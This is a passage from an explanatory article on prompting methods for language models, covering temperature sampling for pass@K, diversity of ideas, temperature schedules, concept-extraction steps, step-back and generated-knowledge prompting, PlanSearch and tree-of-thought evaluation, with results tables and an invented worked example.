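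If questions peak at different temperatures, spreading the attempts over several temperatures should help. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues for this, claiming that different temperatures solve different hard problems. Orly and colleagues tested the idea by calculating the best possible mixture for each K. At some values of K, the mixture beat any single temperature held fixed across all K by about 10%. But most of this advantage disappeared when they also let the single temperature change with K.

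One reason is that splitting the attempts between temperatures leaves fewer at the best temperature for each question. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures, and each has a 4% success rate at its own and almost none at the other's. With 40 attempts per question, a program that makes 20 at each of these temperatures solves each question 56% of the time. If it instead makes all 40 at a temperature in between, it solves each question 70% of the time when the success rate there is 3%, and 33% of the time when it is 1%. Splitting is better only when the success rate at the best temperature is more than about double the rate in between.

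The other reason is that, for any K, most questions hardly affect the choice of temperature. Suppose K is 10 and a badly chosen temperature halves the success rate on every question. An easy question drops from 50% to 25% per attempt, but ten attempts still solve it 94% of the time, down from 99.9%. A very hard question drops from 0.1% to 0.05%, and ten attempts almost always fail either way. The temperature matters much more for a question with a 10% chance per attempt, where pass@10 drops from 65% to 40%. The hardness of that question is close to K, and questions of similar hardness often share a workable temperature.

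So it makes sense to choose the temperature based on the number of samples. The test set used for tuning doesn't have to match the real mix of questions perfectly. When Orly and colleagues tuned the temperature on artificially distorted mixes of easy and hard questions, the chosen temperature usually still worked well on the original mix. Where tuning is impractical, an even spread of temperatures is a reasonable fallback, since it did somewhat worse than a well-tuned single temperature but never by much.

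These results are only a guide for tree-of-thought prompting, because the experiments used complete answers and automatic grading. Pass@K also does not account for the risk that an evaluator picks one of the extra bad candidates produced at a higher temperature.

### Counting different ideas

Semantic diversity is the number of different ideas in a set of samples, and several research teams have measured how much it increases with temperature. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) measured this for tree-of-thought branching. They gave Qwen3-30B creative writing prompts from the NoveltyBench benchmark and collected eight responses to each. A separate classifier then grouped responses that served the same purpose, so eight near-copies would count as one class and eight different responses as eight.

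| Method | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 1.68 | 1.98 | 2.41 |
| Chain of thought | 2.31 | 2.59 | 3.00 |
| Tree-of-thought branching | 1.97 | 2.27 | 2.78 |
| Tree-of-thought branching, with a list of actions in the prompt | 2.38 | 2.76 | 3.29 |
| Branching on chosen actions | 4.24 | 4.57 | 4.94 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 added less than one class of response to ordinary tree-of-thought branching. Even at 1.0, eight samples contained fewer than three different responses on average, slightly fewer than eight plain chains of thought.

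In the last row, the program chooses an action for each branch, which in this test combined a personality trait with the age group of the intended readers. It then writes the opening words of the branch to match, so that the model has to continue in that direction. This method gave more variety at temperature 0.5 than any other method gave at 1.0. Its quality score was also higher, at 3.36 compared with 1.72 for ordinary branching at the same temperature. Human writers score 5.58 for diversity on the benchmark.

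The experiment isolates branching well, because Bamberger and colleagues limited the trees to a single step and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. But it covers only creative writing, where many responses can be good, and someone has to design a suitable list of actions for each task. The technique also requires an interface that lets the program write the start of the model's reply, which the commercial interfaces for GPT, Claude and Gemini do not offer.

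*Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2024) found a limit to how much variety a higher temperature adds on problems with right answers. The study gave GPT-4o-mini a few examples of inputs and outputs and asked it to work out the rule, which changed lists of numbers in one dataset and small coloured grids in the other. The model wrote each guess as a short Python program. Two guesses counted as the same if their programs gave the same outputs for the same inputs, a stricter test than comparing their wording.

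On the list problems that the model failed at temperature 1, eight guesses contained 2.92 different programs on average, and 32 guesses contained 7.89. Many guesses repeated a wrong rule.

Lee and colleagues then tried seven temperatures from 0 to 2. Accuracy stopped rising at 1.0, but the number of different programs kept rising until about 1.33, so the extra variety solved no more problems. At 1.67 and 2.0, many responses contained no usable program. Adding top-p sampling at these two settings removed the broken responses, but diversity then stayed flat. The researchers suspect that top-p sampling caused this, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety the highest temperatures could have given without it. They got better results by giving the model a different concept for each guess.

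*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studies several models that respond to one another over many turns. Within a run, the ideas moved further at intermediate temperatures than at temperature 0 or the highest setting. At high temperatures, the wording could become more varied without a lasting difference in meaning. These runs are much longer than a tree search, but the pattern matches what Lee and colleagues saw.

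*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, by Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), suggests that variety of approach can matter more than variety of text. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own correct solutions to programming problems, then tested them on problems the original model almost never solved. Pass@8 was 4.9% with training data from four ordinary samples per problem, 6.5% when the data was collected at a temperature of 1.5, and 14.3% when the model first listed different approaches and then wrote a solution for each. The experiment measured the effect of training rather than prompting, so it supports the value of different approaches only indirectly.

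Variety can also come from sources other than temperature. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had reasoning models think in languages other than English but answer in English. With Qwen3-8B, the share of distinct answers among 15 samples rose from 29% to 36% on average, and the quality score dropped by about one point out of 100.

### A high temperature first, a low one later

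Early tokens set the direction of a solution, and later ones mostly carry it out, so it is natural to start with a high temperature and lower it as the work proceeds. A program can do this within a single reply, or by giving each call in a staged prompt its own setting. Someone typing a single prompt into a chat window can do neither, because one setting usually applies to the whole reply.

*Let it Calm* (2025) gives a schedule for a single reply. For the token at position t:

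T(t) = max{1 + T_max − exp(t / d), T_min}

The temperature starts at T_max when t = 0 and falls faster and faster until it reaches T_min, at a speed set by the constant d. With T_max = 1.2, T_min = 0.1 and d = 100, it passes 1.0 at token 18 and reaches 0.1 at token 74, so only the first sentence or two would get much extra variety. A variant in *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) uses the same T_max and T_min but holds the temperature steady for the first 10 tokens, because replies often open with a stock phrase such as "Let's think step by step".

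The researchers built these schedules for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from many attempts at the same problem and needs those attempts to differ. A gain in training would not show that the same schedule helps with prompting.

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) gives some separate support for varying the start of a reply more than the rest. It describes a method that adds a few random vectors to the model's input and draws new ones for each attempt. The vectors disturb the first few tokens and can change which token is most likely, which temperature cannot do. As the reply grows, the model attends to them less and continues along the path it has started. Combining this method with ordinary temperature sampling raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem was correct.

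One reason to use different temperatures in separate calls is that proposing requires variety, while checking and copying require consistency. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that a temperature of 0.6 worked better than lower ones for writing proofs, and recommends a low temperature for checking them. This comes from the researchers' experience setting up a benchmark, not from a controlled comparison. For the GPT-5 models, they set the reasoning effort and left temperature alone, since temperature plays a smaller role in newer reasoning models.

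*MTMT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when every call uses a high temperature. Its program builds a thought tree by asking GPT-4o mini a series of smaller questions about a problem, such as how to break it into steps or what similar problems exist. After each reply, another call extracts the useful information into a fixed format, which the program needs to decide what to ask next.

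At temperature 0, MTMT answered 44.0% of 448 graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 38.8% for direct answering. As the temperature rose, MTMT's accuracy eventually fell below that of direct answering. At still higher temperatures, the model could no longer extract the information in the required format, so later steps could not read the earlier output. Li and colleagues ran all their other experiments at temperature 0.

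The broken format explains the failure at the highest temperatures, but accuracy had already dropped before that, probably because wrong intermediate answers fed into later questions. The experiment doesn't separate thought generation from answer extraction, so it can't show whether sampling thoughts at a high temperature and extracting the answer at a low one would have worked. Running extraction at temperature 0 is sensible anyway, because variety doesn't help in that step.

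### Letting the score set the temperature

Instead of following a fixed schedule, a program can raise or lower the temperature according to how well the search is going. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *T² of Thoughts*, added such a rule to the original tree-of-thought method. It comes from particle swarm optimisation, a technique in which many searchers adjust their course using their own best result and the group's best result. For tree i at step n:

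Tᵢ[n] = w · Tᵢ[n−1] + α₁ · (own best − current score) + α₂ · (group best − current score)

The constant w sets how much of the previous temperature carries over, and α₁ and α₂ set how strongly the scores change it. The experiments used w = 1. They also used a single tree, so the two "best" values were the same. In the Game of 24, both α constants were 0.1. With these settings, the temperature rises when the current step scores worse than the earlier best, so the search tries less obvious moves, and it falls when the step scores better.

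For creative writing, the constants were −0.005, which reverses the rule. If the best earlier score was 60 and the current plan scores 70, the temperature rises from 0.7 to 0.8. Stronger plans therefore lead to more varied output, and weaker plans to less. Both versions of the rule seem reasonable, so it is unclear which to use for a new task.

With GPT-4, the new method solved 80% of 50 Game of 24 puzzles. Cai, Zhao and colleagues give the ordinary method's success rate as 74% in their table and 72% in their text. The difference between the methods is three or four puzzles, which could easily be chance. They also ran each method ten times on one puzzle that has several solutions. The ordinary method found two kinds of solution, one of them in nine of the ten runs, while the new method found three kinds, more evenly split. One puzzle is too little to support a general claim about variety.

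The results for creative writing are stronger. GPT-4 rated the coherence of passages written with the new method at 71.4 out of 100 on average, compared with 67.5 for the ordinary method. Human readers compared 50 pairs of passages and preferred the new method in 20, the ordinary method in 9, and neither in 21. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the passages, readers preferred the new method in 24 pairs and the ordinary method in 7, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

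The researchers also tried random temperatures between 0 and 1, which scored 65.3, below the ordinary method's 67.6 in the same comparison. A fixed temperature, such as 0.8 or 0.9, would have been a more useful control, because the rule may have helped just by moving the average temperature to a better level.

*Enhancing Graph of Thought* (Shin and Kim, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of sampling at a high temperature first and a lower one later. It builds a graph in which each node answers the problem, scores its own answer from 0 to 100, and passes a summary of possible mistakes to the nodes below. Scoring and summarising always run at temperature 0. Answering starts at temperature 1, then cools from a maximum of 0.7 along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first and faster in the middle.

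The lowest point of the curve depends on the model's confidence, which combines the score with the probability the model gave to that score. In the researchers' worked example, confidence barely affects the temperature at the start. After the first round, a confidence of 0.08 gives a temperature of 0.70, and a confidence of 0.60 gives 0.67. By the last round, a confidence of 0.68 gives a temperature of 0.05, while a confidence of 0.17 gives 0.44, so the less confident branches keep exploring more.

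Shin and Kim ran the same graph with the temperature fixed at 1 to measure the effect of cooling. The two tasks were sorting long lists of numbers and Frozen Lake, which requires finding a route across a five-by-five grid without stepping into a hole.

| Task | Model | Accuracy with cooling | Accuracy at a fixed temperature of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 128 numbers | GPT-4o mini | 92.1% | 91.7% |
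| Sorting 256 numbers | GPT-4o mini | 88.3% | 87.9% |
| Frozen Lake, 8 holes | GPT-4o mini | 43.0% | 41.0% |
| Frozen Lake, 10 holes | GPT-4o mini | 41.0% | 34.0% |
| Frozen Lake, 8 holes | GPT-4o | 58.8% | 53.3% |
| Frozen Lake, 10 holes | GPT-4o | 59.0% | 60.3% |

Cooling scored higher in five of the six rows, but usually by little. The sorting differences are under half a point. Each Frozen Lake figure comes from only 20 grids, tried three to five times each, so a gap of a few points means little. Shin and Kim describe the two versions as similar on that task. On a third task, merging documents, cooling scored 76.0% and the fixed temperature 75.0%, both below the 77.8% of a plain chain of thought.

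The comparison also has the same gap as the creative writing test. The fixed temperature of 1 is higher than the temperature of nearly all the cooled calls, so the small gains could come from a lower average temperature rather than from the order of hot and cold. Separating these effects would require a third version of the graph, fixed at a middle value such as 0.5. That version might match the schedule, given how well a single tuned temperature did in the pass@K experiments.

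## Extracting key concepts before answering

After a program collects several thoughts about a question, it must turn them into one answer. A tree search scores the thoughts and extends the best ones, while a staged prompt uses a key-concept step to condense them into short notes for the final model call.

### A three-call template

The template below is an illustration and does not come from a published study. Curly brackets mark the places where the program pastes in text.

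| Call | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Thought call, sent three times | "Question: {question}. Do not answer yet. In two or three sentences, describe the ideas that might matter here and why. Do not state or hint at an answer." |
| Concept call, sent once | "Question: {question}. First thoughts, written separately: {thoughts}. Do not answer the question. List the concepts needed to answer it, five at most. Merge thoughts that express the same idea. If thoughts conflict, describe the conflict under 'Disagreements', even when only one thought takes a side. Leave out any answer that a thought gives away." |
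| Answer call, sent once | "Question: {question}. Notes: {concepts}. The notes may contain mistakes. Use those that apply, settle any disagreement and work step by step. Finish with the answer on its own line." |

One answer takes five requests. Each request starts a new conversation, so the model receives only the pasted text. A fairly high temperature suits the thought call, and a low one suits the other two. Someone without code can do the same by hand in five new chats.

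The answer call gets the notes but not the original thoughts. This keeps stray guesses out of the last prompt, but anything the concept call leaves out is lost.

### One question through all three calls

Take this question: "A block of ice floats in a glass of fresh water. Inside the ice is a pebble with a mass of 10 grams and a volume of 4 cubic centimetres. After all the ice has melted, is the water level higher, lower or unchanged?" The replies are invented.

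| Call | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Thought A | The question | "A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so the combined weight of ice and pebble sets the level at the start." |
| Thought B | The question | "This is the melting ice cube puzzle. The meltwater fills exactly the space that the floating ice had pushed aside, so the level should not change." |
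| Thought C | The question | "Once the ice has gone, the pebble sinks. On the bottom it pushes aside only its own volume." |
| Concepts | The question and thoughts A, B and C | "1. A floating object displaces its weight of water. 2. A sunken object displaces its volume. 3. Meltwater fills the space that the weight of the ice had displaced. Disagreements: B treats the block as pure ice, but C has the pebble ending up on the bottom." |
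| Answer | The question and the notes | "The ice makes no difference. While the block floats, the pebble's 10 grams displace 10 cubic centimetres of water. On the bottom the pebble displaces 4. The water loses 6 cubic centimetres of displacement, so the level falls. Answer: lower." |

Thought B hints at an answer, which the instruction prohibited. Its physics is right for pure ice, but its conclusion is wrong for this block. Thoughts A and C are correct but incomplete, since A covers only the start of the melting and C only the end. The concept call lists their two rules together and drops B's guess, leaving only a subtraction. A strong model would probably get this question right without help, so the example shows how text moves between calls but isn't evidence that the calls are worth making.

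### What the notes can add

A model can fail to produce a fact stored in its trained weights, and writing down related facts first sometimes helps the model recall it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reasoning can be switched on or off, on two sets of 1,000 short factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Most of these questions need no chain of deductions. From the model's reasoning on each question, they extracted a list of the facts it mentioned and deleted any line that tied the answer to the question. Then they switched the reasoning off and gave the model the question with the list.

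The model did much better with the facts than with meaningless filler of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with no reasoning and no notes, it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With a list of the first nine kings it correctly named Birendra, and with filler it named the seventh king.

The filler control is important because filler also improves accuracy. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, against 20.6% with reasoning off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, against 45.7%. A single "Let me think." did worse than the repeated version, so the model seems to make some use of the extra computation whatever the words are. Without a filler control, a gain from a concept step over direct answering may therefore be one that any extra text would have produced.

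The notes can also be much shorter than the thoughts and still help. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024), a model described correct programs for contest problems in plain words, at various lengths. GPT-4o-mini then received each problem with its description. Even a description of about 10 tokens raised its success rate significantly, and longer ones raised it further. This is the best case for a concept step, because each description came from a program already known to work, whereas the notes from a real concept call may be wrong.

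### How the notes can mislead

In a second experiment by the same researchers, GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution sketches for each of 75 medium-difficulty problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. For a given sketch, the success rate tended to be close to either 0% or 100%. Once the model has a wrong sketch in its prompt, it rarely writes a program that works, so further attempts from the same sketch are mostly wasted. A wrong concept in the notes is likely to mislead an answer call in the same way. The template includes the line about possible mistakes for this reason, although these experiments don't show that such a warning works.

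False facts do similar damage. Gekhman and colleagues checked every fact in the model's reasoning with a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only true facts ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably account for part of this gap, since they produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. They estimated that keeping only traces with true facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Checking the notes against a reliable source would therefore improve accuracy on factual questions by a few percentage points.

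A concept call can also discard the only correct thought. If four of five thought calls had produced versions of the ice cube puzzle and one had mentioned the sinking pebble, a summary that followed the majority would have left the pebble out. The answer call could then recover the idea only by generating it again. The "Disagreements" heading is meant to prevent this.

The opposite fault is to leave a guess at the answer in the notes. If the notes had included "the level should not change", the answer call might have repeated it, and five requests would have returned the model's first guess. The planted-error experiment by Liao and colleagues suggests that this is a real danger, since their models usually kept a wrong number once it appeared in their own reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues deleted lines that gave away the answer for a different reason, which was that they could not have learned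 anything about the other facts from a list that contained it.

### Tests with one answer per question

Methods that make extra calls often get extra attempts at the answer, and those attempts alone raise the chance of success. The simplest way to separate the effect of the calls from the effect of the attempts is to allow every method one answer per question.

*Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes step-back prompting, the best-known relative of the key-concept step. For a physics question, the first call shows the model a worked example of listing the principles involved and asks it to do the same. The second call asks it to solve the question with those principles in the prompt. One example in the paper asks what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas when its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold. By the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, the pressure falls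 to 2/8, or a quarter, of its original value. Google's PaLM-2L got this question wrong with a chain of thought and right when it wrote out the law first.

The main test used high school questions from the MMLU benchmark, 151 in physics and 203 in chemistry. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, where "step by step" means a plain request for a chain of thought.

| Model | Subject | Direct answering | Step by step | Step-back |
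|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | Physics | 66.4% | 65.0% | 73.2% |
| PaLM-2L | Chemistry | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| Llama2-70B | Physics | 51.9% | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Llama2-70B | Chemistry | 55.7% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 | Physics | 69.4% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | Chemistry | 80.9% | 85.3% | 85.6% |

Step-back prompting looks strong everywhere when compared with direct answering. Compared with chain-of-thought prompting, it gains six to eight points for PaLM-2L and almost nothing for GPT-4, the strongest of the three models. GPT-4's 0.3-point gain in chemistry is less than one question. For Llama2-70B in chemistry, chain-of-thought prompting with one worked example beat step-back prompting with a score of 68.1%.

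The average also combines gains and losses. On the physics questions, stepping back corrected 20.5% of PaLM-2L's answers (31 of 151) and turned 11.9% (18) from right to wrong. The researchers found that more than 90% of the remaining mistakes occurred after the model had stated the principles, mostly in the reasoning or the arithmetic. The model usually chose the right law, so better principles could remove only a small share of these errors.

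On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, step-back prompting scored 84.3% and plain chain-of-thought prompting scored 84.4%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the principles these problems require, such as addition, are too simple to need writing down.

The largest gain came on questions about dates, such as which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954. The model turned this into a broader question about her education, which a search system used to fetch text. Accuracy on this set, TimeQA, rose from 41.5% to 68.7%. But an ordinary search with the original question gave 57.4%, so the abstraction accounts for about 11 of the 27 points. Those 11 points come from better searching, so they are little evidence about a concept step that relies on the model's own knowledge.

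*RAISE* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) later tested step-back prompting on newer models, as a baseline for its own method, and found no consistent benefit.

| Test | Model | Chain of thought | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 42.4% | 44.4% |
| SuperGPQA, hard science | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| SuperGPQA, medium science | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.1% | 15.1% |
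| SuperGPQA, hard engineering | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4% | 22.7% |
| MMLU-Pro biology | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 56.5% |
| MMLU college chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 43.0% |

Step-back prompting was ahead on three sets, tied on one and behind on three. If the GPQA set was the usual one of 198 questions, it led there by four questions. Oh and colleagues think that small models lack the background knowledge to support the intermediate steps they write. Their method, which splits the question into parts and retrieves relevant Wikipedia passages for each, reached 51.0% on GPQA. That fits their explanation, although the method also changes several other things.

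*Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) is an early test of a similar approach for programming, in which the model breaks the task into a short plan and then writes the code from that plan. The chance that a single program was correct was up to 25.4% higher than with direct generation and up to 11.9% higher than with a chain of thought. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 50% would count as 25%, and each is the largest among several comparisons.

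### Tests with many answers per question

Generated-knowledge prompting predates chain-of-thought prompting and already uses most of the staged approach. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-3 five examples written by people, then had it write 20 short statements about each question. For "Penguins have how many wings?", a good example is that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird, while "Penguins have two wings" would be a bad one because it gives the answer away. A second model, usually Google's T5, then answered the question once with each statement and once without any, and the program kept the model's most confident answer.

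This design gives the model more chances, but the researchers also ran a control to isolate the effect of the knowledge. They had GPT-3 write 20 direct answers and used those as the notes instead of the 20 statements. "Tuned" means that the developers had trained the answering model further for this kind of question.

| Test | Answering model | No notes | GPT-3's answers as notes | Knowledge as notes |
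|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense (numbers in everyday facts) | T5 | 67.5% | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | T5 | 39.9% | 51.8% | 47.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | Tuned T5 | 85.2% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Tuned T5 | 69.9% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| QASC (school science) | T5 | 48.2% | 52.5% | 58.3% |
| QASC (school science) | Tuned T5 | 81.8% | 81.5% | 84.0% |

Knowledge statements worked better than ready-made answers in five of the six rows, so the content of the statements mattered as well as their number. The gains were large for the plain T5 and small for the tuned versions. On QASC, accuracy rose with the number of statements up to 20 and then began to decline, perhaps because more of the extra statements were wrong or irrelevant.

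Liu and colleagues tested different ways of combining the statements, and their results are relevant to the risk of losing a minority thought. The plain T5 scored 58.3% on QASC when it answered from the single most convincing statement, 56.3% when its predictions were averaged over all the statements, and 55.9% when they were multiplied. The difference of about two points is modest, but it favours keeping statements separate over blending them.

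Two experts also rated up to 50 statements from each of two tests, choosing only statements that had changed the model's answer from wrong to right or the reverse. They judged 72% of the statements helpful and 13% harmful. But they also judged 21% of those that had turned a right answer into a wrong one helpful, so reading the statements would not catch every one that misleads the model.

PlanSearch, which Wang, Cassano and colleagues built for programming problems, first has the model list three to six observations about the problem, such as a hint about which inputs are difficult. The program then forms every set of zero, one or two observations and asks the model for new observations based on each set. It forms sets again from the new observations, and for each set the model writes a solution in plain words, then a second solution on the assumption that the first is wrong. Finally, the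 model turns each solution into pseudocode, a rough outline of a program, and the pseudocode into Python.

With four observations each time, the number of sets grows from 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 in the first round to 11 × 11 = 121 after the second, which gives 242 solutions. In practice the method produced 300 to 400 programs per problem. No step requires the observations to be true, and many are not.

The table shows results on recent LiveCodeBench contest problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the 200 programs passes all its tests. "Idea first" is a simpler method in which one call writes a solution in words and another turns it into code.

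| Model | One attempt | 200 attempts, straight to code | 200 attempts, idea first | 200 attempts, PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini, a reasoning model | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

The three right-hand columns allow the same number of attempts, so the gains do not come from more tries. PlanSearch does generate more text, about 1,428 tokens per program compared with 244 for going straight to code, and it does better only when the budget exceeds about 10,000 tokens per problem. For o1-mini the gain nearly vanished, partly because few problems were left to solve.

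The table cannot show whether the observations made each attempt better or only made the attempts more varied. Variety seems the likelier explanation, because PlanSearch often lowered the chance that a single attempt was correct, most clearly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that gained most over 200 attempts. Wang, Cassano and colleagues explain that spreading attempts over more ideas makes any one idea less likely, including the right one, but makes it more likely that at least one attempt uses the right one.

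The idea-first method did somewhat better than a chain of thought with the idea and the code in one reply. The researchers suspect that splitting the work into two replies caused the improvement. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a staged prompt and a single prompt with the same content.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of variety from that of better reasoning more cleanly, using a method called Mixture of Concepts. They tested it on the same kind of rule-finding puzzles as in their temperature tests. In one call, the model lists several concepts that might help, such as "arithmetic operations" or "counting". It then guesses the rule in a separate call for each concept, with that concept as a hint, and the guesses are checked against the examples. To test the concept step alone, the researchers also ran the method at temperature 0 with one concept and one guess. The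 table gives the average accuracy over four sets of problems: number lists, coloured grids, short programming tasks and text edits.

| Model | One guess, no concept | One guess, one concept | Eight guesses, no concepts | Eight guesses, eight concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8% | 30.8% | 39.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.0% | 34.8% | 47.6% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.5% | 28.0% | 39.6% | 44.6% |
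| Qwen2.5 72B | 29.5% | 30.4% | 43.7% | 47.8% |

With eight guesses, distinct concepts added 3.3 to 5.0 points for every model. With one guess, the concept added less than a point for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B and lowered GPT-4o's score by about a point. GPT-4o-mini gained four points, mostly on the text edits. Lee and colleagues conclude that the method works by making the guesses more varied.

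This result counts against the three-call template, which gathers all its concepts into one list and answers once. The template keeps the part of the method that helped little and drops the part that worked. But the puzzles require the right idea more than facts, and a single list may help more on questions that depend on a fact the model would otherwise miss. Where a program can check the answers, it is better to send each concept to its own answer call. With 32 guesses from GPT-4o-mini, 16 concepts with two guesses each scored highest, at 52.0%. One guess for each of 32 concepts scored 47.8%, and 32 guesses without concepts scored 45.4%. The second guess may help because a sound idea can still lead to a faulty program.

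The ideas can come from a different model than the one that answers. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a "thinker" model propose ideas, then had GPT-4o-mini answer each question 100 times with a different idea in the prompt each time. The thinker was GPT-4o-mini, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, or a pool of four models that included both. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one attempt was correct.

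| Test | No ideas | Own ideas | GPT-3.5 Turbo's ideas | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 78.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.9% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 95.1% |

Ideas from a weaker second model helped less than the model's own ideas, and a mix of both helped most. On HumanEval, generating ideas with stronger models such as DeepSeek-V3 gave better results, and using 50 or 100 different ideas worked better than reusing a single idea.

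Two controls show that the ideas have to be both relevant and new. On MBPP, another programming test, the success rate was 81.6% with lines of nonsense verse inserted, against 82.1% with nothing inserted. When the researchers varied how closely the inserted text matched the question, ideas about the question did best, while baking suggestions and a word-for-word repeat of the question brought no gain.

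These experiments don't test one idea with one answer, so unlike Lee and colleagues' experiments, they can't separate the value of an idea from the value of variety. The multiple-choice figures need particular caution because a method that spreads 100 answers over more of the options will include the right letter more often, even if its reasoning is no better.

A user who needs one answer also has to find the correct one among the hundred. Suppose 30% of the answers to a question are right and 40% share the same mistake. The set almost certainly contains a right answer, but a majority vote returns the mistake. More variety helps only if it makes the right answer more common than the mistake. When Wang, Chen and colleagues scored MATH by majority vote, the varied prompts gave no consistent gain over asking the same question 100 times.

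## Judging thoughts and searching the tree

A tree search evaluates partial solutions after each step, rather than only comparing finished answers, and continues from those rated best. In the original method, the evaluator is the same model that generates the solutions, given a different prompt.

### Scoring each thought alone

One way to judge is to show the evaluator a single partial solution and ask for a value, such as a number from 1 to 10 or a label. Yao and colleagues used labels for the Game of 24. Their value prompt, which *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* prints in full, begins "Evaluate if given numbers can reach 24 (sure/likely/impossible)". Eight worked examples follow, then the numbers left in the current puzzle. The prompt leaves out the earlier moves, because they don't affect whether the remaining numbers can reach 24.

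Each example tries a few calculations and ends with a label. For 4, 4 and 10, the calculations give 18, then 36, then (10 − 4) × 4 = 24, and the label is "sure". For 5, 7 and 8, they give 20 and 21, followed by the comment that the numbers are "within a reasonable range" and the label "likely". The last column below, which is not in the prompt, gives the result of trying every combination.

| Numbers left | Label in the prompt | Can they make 24? |
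|---|---|---|
| 10, 14 | sure | Yes: 10 + 14 |
| 11, 12 | impossible | No |
| 4, 4, 10 | sure | Yes: (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 4, 9, 11 | sure | Yes: 4 + 9 + 11 |
| 5, 7, 8 | likely | No |
| 5, 6, 6 | likely | Yes: 5 × 6 − 6 |
| 10, 10, 11 | impossible | No |
| 1, 3, 3 | impossible | No |

The two "likely" rows have opposite answers, so the label means only that a few tries did not settle the question. The label is still useful. Princeton NLP's *tree of thoughts llm*, the page for the installable version of the code, shows a sample run that solves 4, 5, 6 and 10 by starting with 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 5, 6 and 6. An evaluator limited to "sure" and "impossible" might have rejected that move.

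Yao and colleagues describe two kinds of reasoning behind the labels. Looking a few moves ahead can confirm a good position, such as 5, 5 and 14, which add up to 24. Common sense can rule out a bad one, such as 1, 2 and 3, which are too small to reach 24. They say the values only need to be roughly right to be helpful.

The program asks for three labels for each partial solution and turns them into a number:

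value = 20 × (number of "sure") + 1 × (number of "likely") + 0.001 × (number of "impossible")

Possible values range from 0.003 to 60. The tutorial calls the weights ad hoc, and with them a single overconfident reply can lift a hopeless position above a promising one. A position labelled "sure" once and "impossible" twice gets 20.002, while one labelled "likely" three times gets 3.

The program repeats the judgement because the labels are random samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.7. Suppose the evaluator labels a solvable position "sure" 70% of the time and a hopeless one "sure" 10% of the time. With one reply each, the solvable position gets more "sure" labels in 63% of comparisons and ties in another 34%. With three replies each, it gets more in 91%. The program adds the values, which gives the same ranking as averaging them because every position gets three replies. Repetition only reduces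 random errors, so it doesn't help if the model misjudges a position every time.

### Voting among several thoughts

Some thoughts are hard to score alone. A plan for a passage of prose leaves no numbers to check, and a score of 7 out of 10 for one plan means little without the others beside it. For their writing task, Yao and colleagues showed the evaluator all five plans at once and asked for the best. The vote prompt has these parts:

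| Text of the prompt | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Given an instruction and several choices, decide which choice is most promising." | Sets the task |
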